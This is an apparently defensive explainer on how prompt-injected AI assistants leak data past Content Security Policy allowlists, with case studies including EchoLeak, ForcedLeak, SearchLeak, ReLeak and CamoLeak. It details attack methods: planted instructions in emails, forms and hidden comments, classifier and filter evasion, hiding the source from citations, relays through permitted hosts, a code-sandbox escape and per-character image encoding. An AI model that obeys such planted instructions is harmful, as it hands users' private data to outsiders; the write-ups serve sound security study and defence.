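### What Microsoft says it does

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely, such as filters that look for suspicious instructions, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes. It lists four routes for data theft: images, links that a user clicks, tools that can send data, and covert channels. In a covert channel, the attacker can learn one bit at a time by observing whether the assistant used a certain tool.

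Microsoft says it blocked image leaks deterministically after a report from Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red. It also looked for variants of the attack and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Where it can't block a route, it asks for the user's explicit consent. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to send it.

The post does not specify which links count as untrusted or which forms of markup the block covers. The guarantee depends on those details because a deterministic rule works every time on the cases it covers but has no effect on others.

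Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* explains that when a company builds its own agents in Copilot Studio, an administrator can block all images and clickable links in the agents' answers. Users then see a short notice in their place. The setting has no list of permitted hosts, so it blocks all of them or none. Since Microsoft describes the setting as consistent across all channels, it should also remove links that Teams would otherwise preview.

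### What Google says it does

Google takes the strict approach to images and a looser one to links. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the sanitizer in the Gemini app and in Workspace, Google's office suite, doesn't render images from external addresses. Google concludes that the image leak used in EchoLeak does not apply to Gemini. Gemini checks links using detection based on Safe Browsing, Google's service for spotting dangerous websites, and replaces links it flags with the words "suspicious link removed".

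That second check is closer to a blocklist than an allowlist. It works well against domains Google already knows are dangerous. But an attacker who only wants to read a server log can register a new domain that has never hosted a fake login page or a virus, so Google may not have flagged it yet.

According to Google's help page for administrators, Gemini also checks emails and files for suspicious links and instructions before it answers, and leaves out any email or file that fails. In the invented case, this check could remove the supplier's price list before the model read it. If it didn't, the image rule would still apply.

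Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that a central "Policy Engine" controls the checks on addresses. Google's engineers can respond to a new attack by changing the engine's configuration, for instance by adding a text pattern to block, which is faster than retraining a model. Such a pattern is a useful stopgap, but an attacker may be able to evade it by writing the same thing another way.

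*The Trifecta*, by the security firm Tenable, reports that Gemini used several of these defences: it filtered image Markdown, sent links through a Google address and cut off suspicious answers. Tenable's researchers therefore tried to get data out through Gemini's browsing tool, which makes its own requests and wasn't covered by the checks on displayed answers. Google's image rule also didn't protect users of Antigravity, another Google product.

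### What Salesforce says it does

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, chose an allowlist for links as well as images. Willison recounts in *ForcedLeak* that it did so after researchers stole data through an expired domain in its CSP. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that from 8 September 2025, administrators would have to approve every external address that the company's AI agents generate or call. Missing addresses could disrupt the service, so administrators had to identify in advance the ones their agents needed.

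PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* reports that when the Salesforce web app displays an answer from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, it replaces every address that is not on the allowlist with `[URL_REDACTED]`. This applies to addresses in Markdown, HTML and CSS, the page-styling language, which can load background images. It removes unlisted links as well as images, so the user has nothing to click. The protection covers only chat in the web app, and PromptArmor recommends other defences, such as human approval, for the tools that an agent can call.

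The browser's policy also uses the same list. Salesforce requires each trusted address to have at least one directive from either CSP or the permissions policy, which controls browser features such as the camera. An administrator can therefore trust a host for one purpose without allowing images from it. PromptArmor advises leaving out `img-src` unless the agent needs to show images from that host, and avoiding wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can publish.

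That advice is harder to follow because Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add their connected data sources to the list, and gives `https://docs.google.com` as an example. A company that keeps its files in Google Drive needs that entry for its links to work. But the entry also covers documents and forms that anyone with a Google account can create on the same host.

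## What goes wrong when outsiders can use a permitted domain?

Anyone who adds an entry such as `https://docs.google.com` to an allowlist assumes that they can trust everyone who can receive data at that domain, not just its owner. Many companies trust Google with their files but have no reason to trust every person with a Google account.

An allowlist assumes that outsiders can't receive data sent to a permitted domain. This is true of a server that only the operators use, but not of a shared domain, where many unrelated customers can publish pages or receive data. The assumption can also become false years after the list was written, if the domain changes hands. Researchers have used these weaknesses against four AI products. In all four, the browser followed the policy correctly and the data still reached an outsider.

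### Writer.com and CloudFront

Writer.com sells companies a writing assistant that can draw on web pages and uploaded files. In November 2023, its policy permitted images from `*.cloudfront.net`. CloudFront is Amazon's content delivery network, which keeps copies of customers' files on servers near the people who download them. By default, Amazon gives each customer an address ending in `.cloudfront.net`, so the wildcard covered every CloudFront customer's address.

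Writer didn't publish a reason for the entry, but it was probably convenience. Many software companies keep their icons and pictures on CloudFront, and the wildcard avoids the need to list each address. Adobe, for example, asks companies with restricted networks to allow `*.cloudfront.net` so that its apps work properly.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes how an outsider could use a permitted domain to steal data. The researchers put instructions in white type on a web page and uploaded a file of invented customer data, including social security numbers and salaries, to Writer.com. When they asked for a report based on both, the answer included an image whose URL pointed to their own CloudFront address and contained the file's contents in its query string. They then read the data in their CloudFront logs.

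PromptArmor reported the problem to Writer on 29 November. On 5 December Writer replied, "We do not consider this to be a security issue", saying that real customer accounts could not access any website. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, heard nothing more, and published its findings on 15 December. By 19 December Writer had stopped displaying Markdown images and clickable links.

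Writer's reply addressed how the instructions got in. Even if it had been right about customer accounts, an uploaded document could have contained the same instructions, and the policy would still have let the data out. The eventual fix did more than remove the wildcard, but PromptArmor had also demonstrated leaks through links, which no image rule would have stopped.

### Google Bard and Apps Script

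In 2023, Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, had a policy that permitted images from `*.google.com` and `*.googleusercontent.com`, among other places. But anyone with a Google account can use Apps Script to write a small program, much like a macro in an Office document, and run it at an address on `script.google.com`.

Johann Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* that Bard's policy blocked images from servers outside the allowlist. So he wrote an Apps Script program that copied the query of every request into a Google Doc, and found a setting that let anyone call the program without logging in.

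The planted instructions were in a second Google Doc. Bard had recently gained access to users' documents and email, and an attacker can share a document with someone who never asked for it. After Bard read the document, its answer included an image whose URL pointed to the program and contained words from the user's earlier conversation in the query string.

Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September 2023. When he asked about progress on 19 October, Google said it had fixed the problem. The policy had not changed and images still loaded, so he concluded that Google had probably added a filter against inserting data into image addresses. If so, Bard's protection now depended on that filter, because the policy still permitted Apps Script.

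Apps Script caused trouble again in 2024, when Embrace The Red found that links to its programs also skipped Colab's confirmation page.

### Superhuman and Google Forms

Superhuman makes an email app with an AI assistant. In December 2025, its policy permitted images from the exact host `docs.google.com`. Superhuman's developers may have added this host because people often share Google documents by email, though neither Superhuman nor the researchers gave a reason. The same host serves Google Forms, which lets anyone with a Google account publish a questionnaire and read the responses.

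PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how a form can collect data from an image request. The creator of a Google Form can make a link that contains the answers and submits them when opened. Browsers fetch images with GET requests, which are meant for retrieving data. Web forms that save data usually expect POST requests, but Google Forms also accepts answers by GET. When a browser tries to load the link as an image, it therefore submits the form, and Google saves the answers even though no image comes back.

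A strict `form-action` directive would not have stopped this attack, because the browser was loading an image, not submitting a form on the page. The responses appeared in the attacker's Google account, so the attacker didn't need a server, a program or access to any logs.

In PromptArmor's test, the planted instructions arrived in an email that the user never opened. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant read that email along with the others. Its answer then sent the emails' contents to the researchers' form. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails from a single answer, including financial, legal and medical information, and also extracted parts of more than 40 emails in one answer.

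PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. It released further fixes on 18 December and 11 January, and PromptArmor published the case on 12 January 2026.

Removing `docs.google.com` from the list would not have blocked every route that PromptArmor found. The email assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker could also have sent the data directly to their own server. Superhuman Go, a related product, displayed an image from the researchers' domain.

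### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In ForcedLeak, the permitted domain had expired. Noma Labs, the research team of the security company Noma Security, published the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. Its report reproduces the policy's image directive, which contained 22 host entries, 15 of them with wildcards. One was `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`. The name suggests that Salesforce once used the domain for its content management system. The entry remained after the registration lapsed, and the researchers bought the domain for $5.

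If a company doesn't renew its domain name, the name eventually goes back on sale, and the buyer controls every address under it. The buyer can also get a valid encryption certificate, because certificate authorities check who currently controls the domain. The name still matches the allowlist, so the browser accepts it as it did before the sale.

The instructions came in through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a public form on a company's website for potential customers, or leads. Most fields in the form allowed only 40 or 80 characters, too few for the researchers' purpose, but the description field allowed 42,000. An employee then asked Agentforce to look at the new lead and answer its questions. The agent also followed the planted instructions, looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads, and put them in the URL of an image on the expired domain.

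Noma reported the attack on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to Willison, audited and corrected its CSP before adding its Trusted URLs control.

Regaining the domain would not have been enough without the other changes. The same image list included `*.amazonaws.com`, under which any Amazon customer can rent storage, and `*.cloudinary.com`, the domain of an image-hosting service. An attacker with an Amazon account could have tried the approach that worked against Writer, without buying a domain. The list also contained `*.force.com` and `*.vf.force.com`, although the first covers the second. The duplicate is harmless, but it suggests that people added entries more often than they reviewed them.

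The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found further leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft have both released patches.

### Three causes and three remedies

The Writer and Bard attacks depended on shared hosting, which let outsiders set up their own address or program on a permitted domain. Superhuman permitted a service that stores what it receives and shows it to the account holder. Salesforce permitted a domain whose ownership had lapsed.

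Developers can narrow the allowlist entries, audit them regularly, or serve assets from separate domains that hold only files the company itself publishes, but none of these measures would have prevented all four leaks.

| Product and entry | Cause | Narrower entry | Regular audit | Separate asset domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer: `*.cloudfront.net` | Shared hosting | Yes, by naming only Writer's own address | Only if the reviewer asked who else could use the domain | Yes |
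| Bard: `*.google.com` | Shared hosting | Yes, by naming only the hosts that serve Bard's images | Only if the reviewer knew about Apps Script | Yes |
| Superhuman: `docs.google.com` | A service that stores what it receives | Not reliably, because the entry already named one exact host | Only if the reviewer knew how Google Forms handles image requests | Yes, if the policy permitted images from nowhere else |
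| Agentforce: `*.my-salesforce-cms.com` | Lapsed ownership | No, because the buyer controls every name under the domain | Yes | No, because an asset domain can expire too |

A narrower list for Bard might have looked like Microsoft's policy for Bing Chat, which lists four exact hosts. Writer could have listed its own CloudFront address or given that address a name under its own domain. *Domains that need to be added to your allowlist*, a help page from the training company O'Reilly, includes `cfvod.kaltura.com`, a name that its video supplier Kaltura uses for CloudFront. Customers can permit that name without permitting everyone else's CloudFront addresses.

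A company's own subdomain also needs maintenance if a DNS record points it to a cloud service. If the company cancels the service but forgets to remove the record, an outsider may be able to claim the abandoned address and receive the requests. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) examined website policies for a related danger, and counted a policy as exploitable if it permitted a vulnerable subdomain that gave an attacker the abilities needed for the attack. A wildcard over a company's own domain permits all its forgotten subdomains, so exact names are safer there too.

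Removing `docs.google.com` from `img-src` is more reliable than narrowing Superhuman's entry for that host to one folder to exclude Google Forms, because the browser ignores the folder after a redirect. With the host removed, the browser would no longer submit data to the form by itself, though a link to the form would still submit the data if the user clicked it.

Separate asset domains would have helped in three of the cases, if the policy had permitted images from nowhere else. O'Reilly, for example, keeps its static files and fonts on `oreillystatic.com`. An assistant that has to show pictures from customers' documents could copy the pictures to such a domain when it imports the documents, before the model writes anything. The company would then have to make sure outsiders can't upload programs to the domain or read its logs.

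Putting users' files on a separate domain has no effect if the allowlist permits that domain too. Framer, which makes a tool for building websites, has separate domains that, judging by their names, hold its own files (`framerstatic.com`) and its users' files (`framerusercontent.com`). It advises companies with restricted networks to allow both, along with five other domains, because parts of the product may otherwise fail. Users complain immediately when a file they need is blocked, but an entry that is too broad may go unnoticed until someone abuses it.

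### Keeping the list up to date

Checking only who owned each domain would have caught the problem at Salesforce but missed the other three, because Amazon still owned `cloudfront.net` and Google still owned its domains. A reviewer also has to find out who else can publish or receive data on each domain, and whether any service there saves the contents of a request. This requires some knowledge of the host's products, which can change after the review.

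Checking whether the assistant still needs an entry is easier. The operators can keep enforcing the current policy while also sending a second, report-only policy that omits the entry. If no reports arrive over a few weeks of normal use, they can probably delete the entry, though a rarely used feature may still depend on it.

Software can handle some of the ownership checks. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) presents LiMS, a system for websites that load files from other companies. One danger it considers is that a domain listed in a site's CSP expires and someone else registers it. With LiMS, a script in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and checks with the site's server whether the destination still meets the administrators' rules. These rules can cover the file itself or the network that supplies it. If a destination fails, LiMS temporarily blocks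 it for all visitors and alerts the administrators.

In a simulation on 450 domains, LiMS added hundreds of milliseconds to the first load of a page and very little to later loads. It also checks links, which CSP doesn't cover. But if its script repeatedly fails to reach the site's server, it stops blocking requests, so a site would still need its CSP. LiMS also catches only what its rules look for. A rule that checks for a change of owner would not have flagged CloudFront or Google Forms, which were working as their owners intended.

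Even a brief review should rule out some hosts. In November 2025, the default allowlist for the browsing tool in Google's Antigravity included `webhook.site`, as Willison notes in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. That service lets anyone create an address and read the requests sent to it. Other hosts are harder to judge, such as a permitted API that accepts uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's. Willison calls it "tricky" to find domains that nobody can use to extract data.

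## Can a permitted service pass the data on to an address that is not permitted?

A permitted domain can leak data even if no outsider can publish pages there or read its logs. Some services act as relays, fetching another address given to them in a request. The browser sends the private data to the permitted service, which sends it on to the attacker's server. Researchers have repeatedly found relays that worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email, files and chats. The first were in SharePoint and Teams, and later ones were in Bing.

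### How a relay differs from a redirect

Many services legitimately fetch addresses for their users. A messaging service fetches a linked page to make a preview, and an image search engine fetches a picture to look for similar ones.

Suppose the small firm with the poisoned price list permits images from `helper.example`, which makes previews. The planted text could lead the model to write this image address:

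`https://helper.example/preview?page=stranger.example/discount-15`

The browser checks the address against the policy, ignoring the query, and sends the request because the host is permitted. The server at `helper.example` then requests `stranger.example/discount-15`, and the stranger finds the discount in the log.

If `helper.example` used a redirect, it would instead tell the browser to request the stranger's address. The browser would check that address against the policy and refuse. Reports on security flaws sometimes use "redirect" for both methods, but only the relay gets the data to the stranger's address.

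| | Redirect | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the second request | The user's browser | The permitted service |
| Does the page's policy apply to it? | Yes | No |
| Whose network address appears in the log of the second server | The user's | The service's |
| Does data reach a host that is not on the list? | No | Yes |

Developers can test for this by giving the service an address on their own server. If the service redirects, it replies with a status code in the 300s, and the browser makes the next request. If the service relays, the browser gets an ordinary reply, and the developers' server logs a request from the service's network.

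### EchoLeak (June 2025)

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a zero-click attack. Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant passages and could pick up the attacker's text.

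A short email would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections. They presented each section as a guide to a subject, such as staff leave or training new employees, and repeated the instructions in every section. This led Copilot to retrieve the email when users asked about various topics.

The attack then got past five defences:

1. Microsoft's classifier looks for planted instructions before the text reaches the model. The researchers worded the email as if they were addressing its human recipient, and never mentioned Copilot or AI.
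2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed links in reference-style Markdown.
3. The filter also removed outside images, and missed the reference style there too.
4. The Content Security Policy permitted images only from listed hosts. The researchers used a relay on one of them.
5. Copilot can name the sources behind an answer. The email told its reader never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

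Ravia prints the policy's whole list of image sources. It has 43 lines, 14 of which are duplicates. Of the 29 different entries, 11 contain wildcards. Judging by the names, nearly all the entries are for Microsoft's own services.

One entry was `*.sharepoint.com`. SharePoint is Microsoft's service for internal websites, and each customer gets a name under that domain, so it is a shared domain. The researchers first tried to receive data on their own SharePoint site, much as Rehberger had done with Apps Script. That failed because SharePoint no longer let customers run their own server code in a page or pass the query string to an automated task.

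They then found a SharePoint feature that fetches content from another address to embed it in a page. This worked as a relay, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They kept searching and found a Microsoft Teams address that also worked as a relay and required no invitation.

Microsoft began repairs in April, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* mentions two changes. Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and customers can reportedly keep outside messages out of some of its answers. These changes make it harder to get instructions into Copilot or to disguise an image, but neither shortens the list of permitted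 hosts.

### Was the Teams address an open redirect?

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends visitors on to whatever site the request names. Willison is right that the list was very wide, but an open redirect would not have been enough, because the attacker's server wasn't on the list and the browser would have refused to follow the redirect there.

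The evidence suggests that permitted services can relay requests to outside addresses. Ravia writes that the SharePoint server makes its request "on behalf of the client" and that the Teams address has the same outcome. The Teams address takes an outside address as a parameter and has a path ending in `content`, which suggests that it returns the content at that outside address. Reddy and Gujral call the Teams address a proxy and classify the fault as server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests the attacker chooses.

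Both reports also contain a confusing detail. Browsers follow redirects for images and check each new address against the policy, but Ravia says that a browser expecting an image won't follow them. Reddy and Gujral say that the attacker's log could show the network address of either a Microsoft server or the victim. It could show the victim's address only if the browser had made the second request, which the policy should have blocked.

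The difference between a redirect and a relay affects the fix. A developer who reads that EchoLeak used an open redirect might close every redirect on the allowlisted hosts but leave every relay working.

### SearchLeak (June 2026)

A year later, the security company Varonis used Bing to get data out of Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through a company's email, calendars and files. Microsoft released its advisory for the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026) on 15 June.

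This attack needed one click but no email in the mailbox. A search page often accepts the user's query as part of its web address, so that people can save or share a search. Copilot's search page did this too, but it passed the query to a model that treated the query as instructions. An attacker could put instructions in a link and send it by any messaging app. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to block it.

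When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the mailbox and wrote an HTML image whose address contained the title of an email. Microsoft's defence was to wrap the answer in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text. But Copilot added the code block only when the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

The policy still blocked requests to the attacker's server. But it permitted `*.bing.com`, and Bing lets people search with an image by supplying its URL. Varonis made a request to this feature containing the URL of its own server, with the email's title in the path. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server contacted Varonis. Varonis states that the fetch came from Bing's infrastructure and not from the victim's browser, which confirms that the permitted service acted as a relay.

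Stealing an email's title can expose a login code, because services often put these codes in the subject line. An attacker who already had the victim's password for another site could request a code there and use SearchLeak to read it, if the victim clicked in time. Varonis says the same method could reach calendar entries and files.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its highest severity level. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* lists a score of only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Under CVSS, a flaw scores lower if the attack needs an action by the user, and the record lists SearchLeak as needing one. EchoLeak, which needed no user action, scored 9.3.

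Varonis notes that SearchLeak needed all three faults: the query that acted as an instruction, the late code block and the relay. Repairing any one of them would have stopped the attack, but could have left the other two in place for the next one. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says that Microsoft made the repair in its back end, but that doesn't show which fault Microsoft removed.

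### ReLeak (December 2026)

The team that found EchoLeak reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them on 3 December 2026. The team now works as Cato AI Labs, because Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attacks start like EchoLeak, with an email that can stay unread until Copilot retrieves it to answer an ordinary question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's injection filters blocked none of them. The attacks differ in how the data leaves.

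| Route | What the planted text makes Copilot do | What contacts the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (CVE-2026-124115) | Write an image address that contains the data | Bing | 15 November |
| Saved file (CVE-2026-124132) | Save a document with a link that contains the data | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| Code (CVE-2026-78501) | Run a program that sends the data | Copilot's code sandbox | 17 September |

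The image route closely resembles SearchLeak but needs no click. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the browser loads the image automatically and that Bing then makes its own request to the attacker's server. So this was also a relay, and Copilot's policy again did not control the second request.

The saved-file route didn't need a browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's servers process new files in the background. During that processing, the servers followed the link in the file. The Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) says that in Cato's tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A company that checked only what happened during the chat would have missed the transfer.

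As with link previews in messaging apps, the image list in Copilot's web page has no effect on this processing.

The most direct route was through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that Microsoft's documentation says has no network traffic in or out. That amounts to an empty egress allowlist. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to their own server, without using a permitted host or a relay.

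Microsoft rated this flaw critical, and according to Antipov its CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Rubrik Zero Labs demonstrated another escape from that kind of sandbox, called ChatMate. A malicious document made Copilot run code, break out of the sandbox and open a channel through which an outsider could ask the assistant more questions. The code interpreter is also available to agents that companies build with Copilot Studio, though nobody has confirmed that ReLeak worked there.

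Cato's researchers directed AI agents to find these routes. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Attackers can now automate much of the work of searching a long allowlist for such routes, work that Aim Labs called tedious when it searched SharePoint and Teams.

### What is known of real attacks

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak were research demonstrations, and there are no known cases of criminals using them. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory, marks the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Exploit Intel's record for SearchLeak includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation. Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published.

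Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak is probably the strongest of these, because Microsoft runs both the assistant and the Teams relay and can search the records of both for external addresses. Cato can't see those records, so its statement means only that it knows of no case.

Customers would have trouble spotting such a theft themselves. A company's network monitor shows an employee's browser contacting Bing, which is routine, but not Bing contacting the attacker. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image addresses and for Copilot search links with unusual queries. That could help with SearchLeak, where the instructions are in the link, but ReLeak's saved-file route involves no connection from the company's network.

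### Why the fault returned after EchoLeak

A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". According to Faisal, Cato's reasons were that Copilot still couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft had since given Copilot more abilities, each of which created another way for data to get out.

This explains the saved files and the code well, but it explains the image route less well because that route used nothing new. The list Ravia published in June 2025 already contained `*.bing.com`, in the same policy as the Teams entry that EchoLeak used, and Bing's search by image address is a public feature. If Microsoft had checked the 29 entries after EchoLeak for hosts that would fetch an address for a visitor, Bing should have been one of the first it found.

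The third case is harder to excuse because Cato reported its Bing route at most eleven weeks after Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak. Microsoft may have repaired the search page or the late code block in June and left image search alone. Or it may have closed the image search feature, and Cato found another in Bing that did the same. Either way, Bing stayed on the allowlist and could still relay data. The patch for the image route came between 87 and 109 days after the report, which suggests that the fix took more than deleting a line.

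Part of the difficulty is probably that each half of the fault looks harmless to the developers responsible for it. Copilot's developers see Bing as a Microsoft service and a sensible source of pictures, and Bing's developers built the feature to fetch pictures from any address. The standard precaution against server-side request forgery doesn't help, because it stops a server from fetching addresses inside the company's own network, while an attacker collecting data wants the server to contact an address on the public internet.

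### Dropping the entry, limiting its path or changing the service

The quickest step the assistant's developers can take is to remove the relay's host from the image list. The browser then blocks the first request, so the relay never receives the data. Any pictures the assistant showed from that host will also disappear, unless the developers copy them to a host that only serves stored files.

Replacing a wildcard with exact names is a weaker version of this. Microsoft's 2023 Bing Chat policy listed four exact hosts and no wildcard, but one was `www.bing.com`, the host that SearchLeak used for image search. A short list protects against relays only if someone has checked what each host on it will fetch.

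Limiting the entry to a folder seems to avoid the cost. If `helper.example` keeps its icons in one folder and makes previews in another, the policy can permit only `https://helper.example/icons/`. The browser will refuse an image address that leads directly to the preview feature. But the folder no longer counts after a redirect, so an attacker can combine the two kinds of fault:

1. The model writes an image address on some other permitted host that has an open redirect.
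2. That host redirects the browser to the preview feature on `helper.example`, with the private data still in the address.
3. The browser checks only the scheme, host and port, and makes the request.
4. `helper.example` fetches the stranger's address and delivers the data.

An open redirect is no use to the attacker by itself, but here it leads to the relay. Microsoft's allowlist had 29 entries and 11 wildcards, so Microsoft would have had to rule out open redirects on many servers before it could rely on a folder.

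The most thorough repair is to stop the service from fetching arbitrary addresses. This also protects every other website that permits the same host. If the service can't give up the feature altogether, it can restrict it in several ways:

- It can accept outside addresses only in POST requests, which an image in an answer can't trigger. The same change would have stopped the theft through Google Forms.
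- It can fetch only addresses that it already knows, such as pictures in a search engine's index. An address that the model has just made up, with a login code in it, would not be there.
- It can require a signature, a code that only the host application can compute for a given address. The host application must then sign only addresses that come from a trusted source. If it signs every image address in the model's answer, it will sign the attacker's too.

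Varonis recommends reviewing the permitted domains for any that fetch addresses supplied by users. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for hosts run by other companies, because those companies can add a preview feature at any time without telling the sites that permit them. Removing those hosts from the allowlist is safer. Microsoft owns Copilot, Teams and Bing, so it could both shorten the list and change the services.

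ReLeak's other two routes need fixes elsewhere. Microsoft's background file processing needs its own egress allowlist, or it has to ignore outside addresses in files that Copilot created. The code sandbox already had the right rule, to allow no connections, but Microsoft had to make the sandbox enforce it.

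## Can data leak when every permitted address is fixed in advance?

A Content Security Policy ignores the query string, so the model can add any text there to an address on a permitted host. A stricter rule allows only exact, pre-approved addresses, which prevents the model from inserting a discount or a password. But the model can still encode data in which approved addresses it uses and in what order.

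Suppose the poisoned price list refers to ten small pictures on the stranger's server, one for each digit, and the firm's host application has approved all ten addresses. If the model follows the planted instructions, it shows the pictures that match the digits of the discount. For a discount of 15%, the answer contains picture 1 and then picture 5. Neither address contains anything private, but the stranger can read the discount from the order of the requests in the server's log.

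### How GitHub's Camo proxy checks an address

Researchers used this method in 2025 against GitHub, a website where many developers keep their code. GitHub's policy permits images only from its own hosts, so when people put pictures from other sites into their comments and project pages, GitHub fetches them through an image proxy called Camo.

Camo is older than chat assistants. GitHub first used it to avoid browser warnings about unencrypted pictures on encrypted pages. In 2014, GitHub extended it to all outside pictures so that other sites would no longer receive information about the reader's browser (*Proxying User Images*, 2014).

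Camo is a relay, but it fetches a picture only if GitHub has signed the address:

1. Someone saves a comment with a picture from `pictures.example`.
2. GitHub computes a signature from the picture's address and a secret key. It then replaces the address with one on `camo.githubusercontent.com` that contains both the signature and the original address.
3. A reader's browser requests the new address.
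4. Camo computes the signature again and fetches the picture only if the two match.

According to GitHub's description of Camo, the signature is 40 characters long. If planted text makes the model add a discount to the picture's address, the signature no longer matches and Camo refuses the request.

Anyone can get an address signed by sending GitHub some Markdown that contains it. An attacker has to do this before the attack, without knowing the private data, so it seems harmless.

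### CamoLeak (2025)

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Omer Mayraz got around this in June 2025. GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, reads the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Mayraz put instructions there in a comment that GitHub doesn't display but Copilot reads. Copilot has the permissions of whoever is asking, so it could also read that user's private projects.

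Mayraz had GitHub sign one address for every letter and symbol he might need. All of them led to his server, which returned a transparent image one pixel wide. The hidden comment contained the list and an instruction for the model to spell out private text with these images. As the victim's browser loaded the images, Camo fetched each one from Mayraz's server, and he could read the text in the server's log. He obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for an Amazon access key and send him the result.

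Repeated letters were a problem because a browser that has just loaded a picture usually reuses its copy instead of requesting it again. Mayraz therefore had the model add a random number to the end of each Camo address. The browser treated the longer address as new, and Camo accepted it because the signature covers only the picture's original address. GitHub's check was thus slightly looser than an exact match of the whole address, which would have blocked the random numbers. But Mayraz could have prepared several signed addresses for each letter instead.

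GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* says the fix stops Camo from being used to leak private information. Legit Security says GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat altogether. That closes the zero-click route, but Mayraz had also shown Copilot writing a link that would send him private data if the user clicked it.

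### How much a choice of address can carry

*CamoLeak* shows that data can leak even through a list of fixed addresses, but an operator also needs to know how much data can leak. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) holds that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity and must give that capacity as a number.

If the model requests one address out of N, the owner of the log learns which of N possibilities it chose. That conveys at most log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. With k requests in order there are Nᵏ possible sequences, so the most they can convey is:

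log₂ (Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N bits

Suppose an attacker wants an API key of 40 characters, each from an alphabet of 64 symbols, and has prepared one address per symbol:

- One request conveys log₂ 64 = 6 bits, or one character.
- The key contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits.
- The attacker needs 240 ÷ 6 = 40 requests.

A single free-form address could carry the whole key, whereas fixing the addresses in advance limits each request to a fortieth of it. But one answer can include 40 invisible images, which is enough to leak the whole key.

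Doubling the number of prepared addresses lets the attacker send only one more bit per request. With 4,096 addresses, one for each pair of characters, each request carries 12 bits, so sending the key takes 20 requests. Sending it in one request would require 2²⁴⁰ addresses, a 73-digit number.

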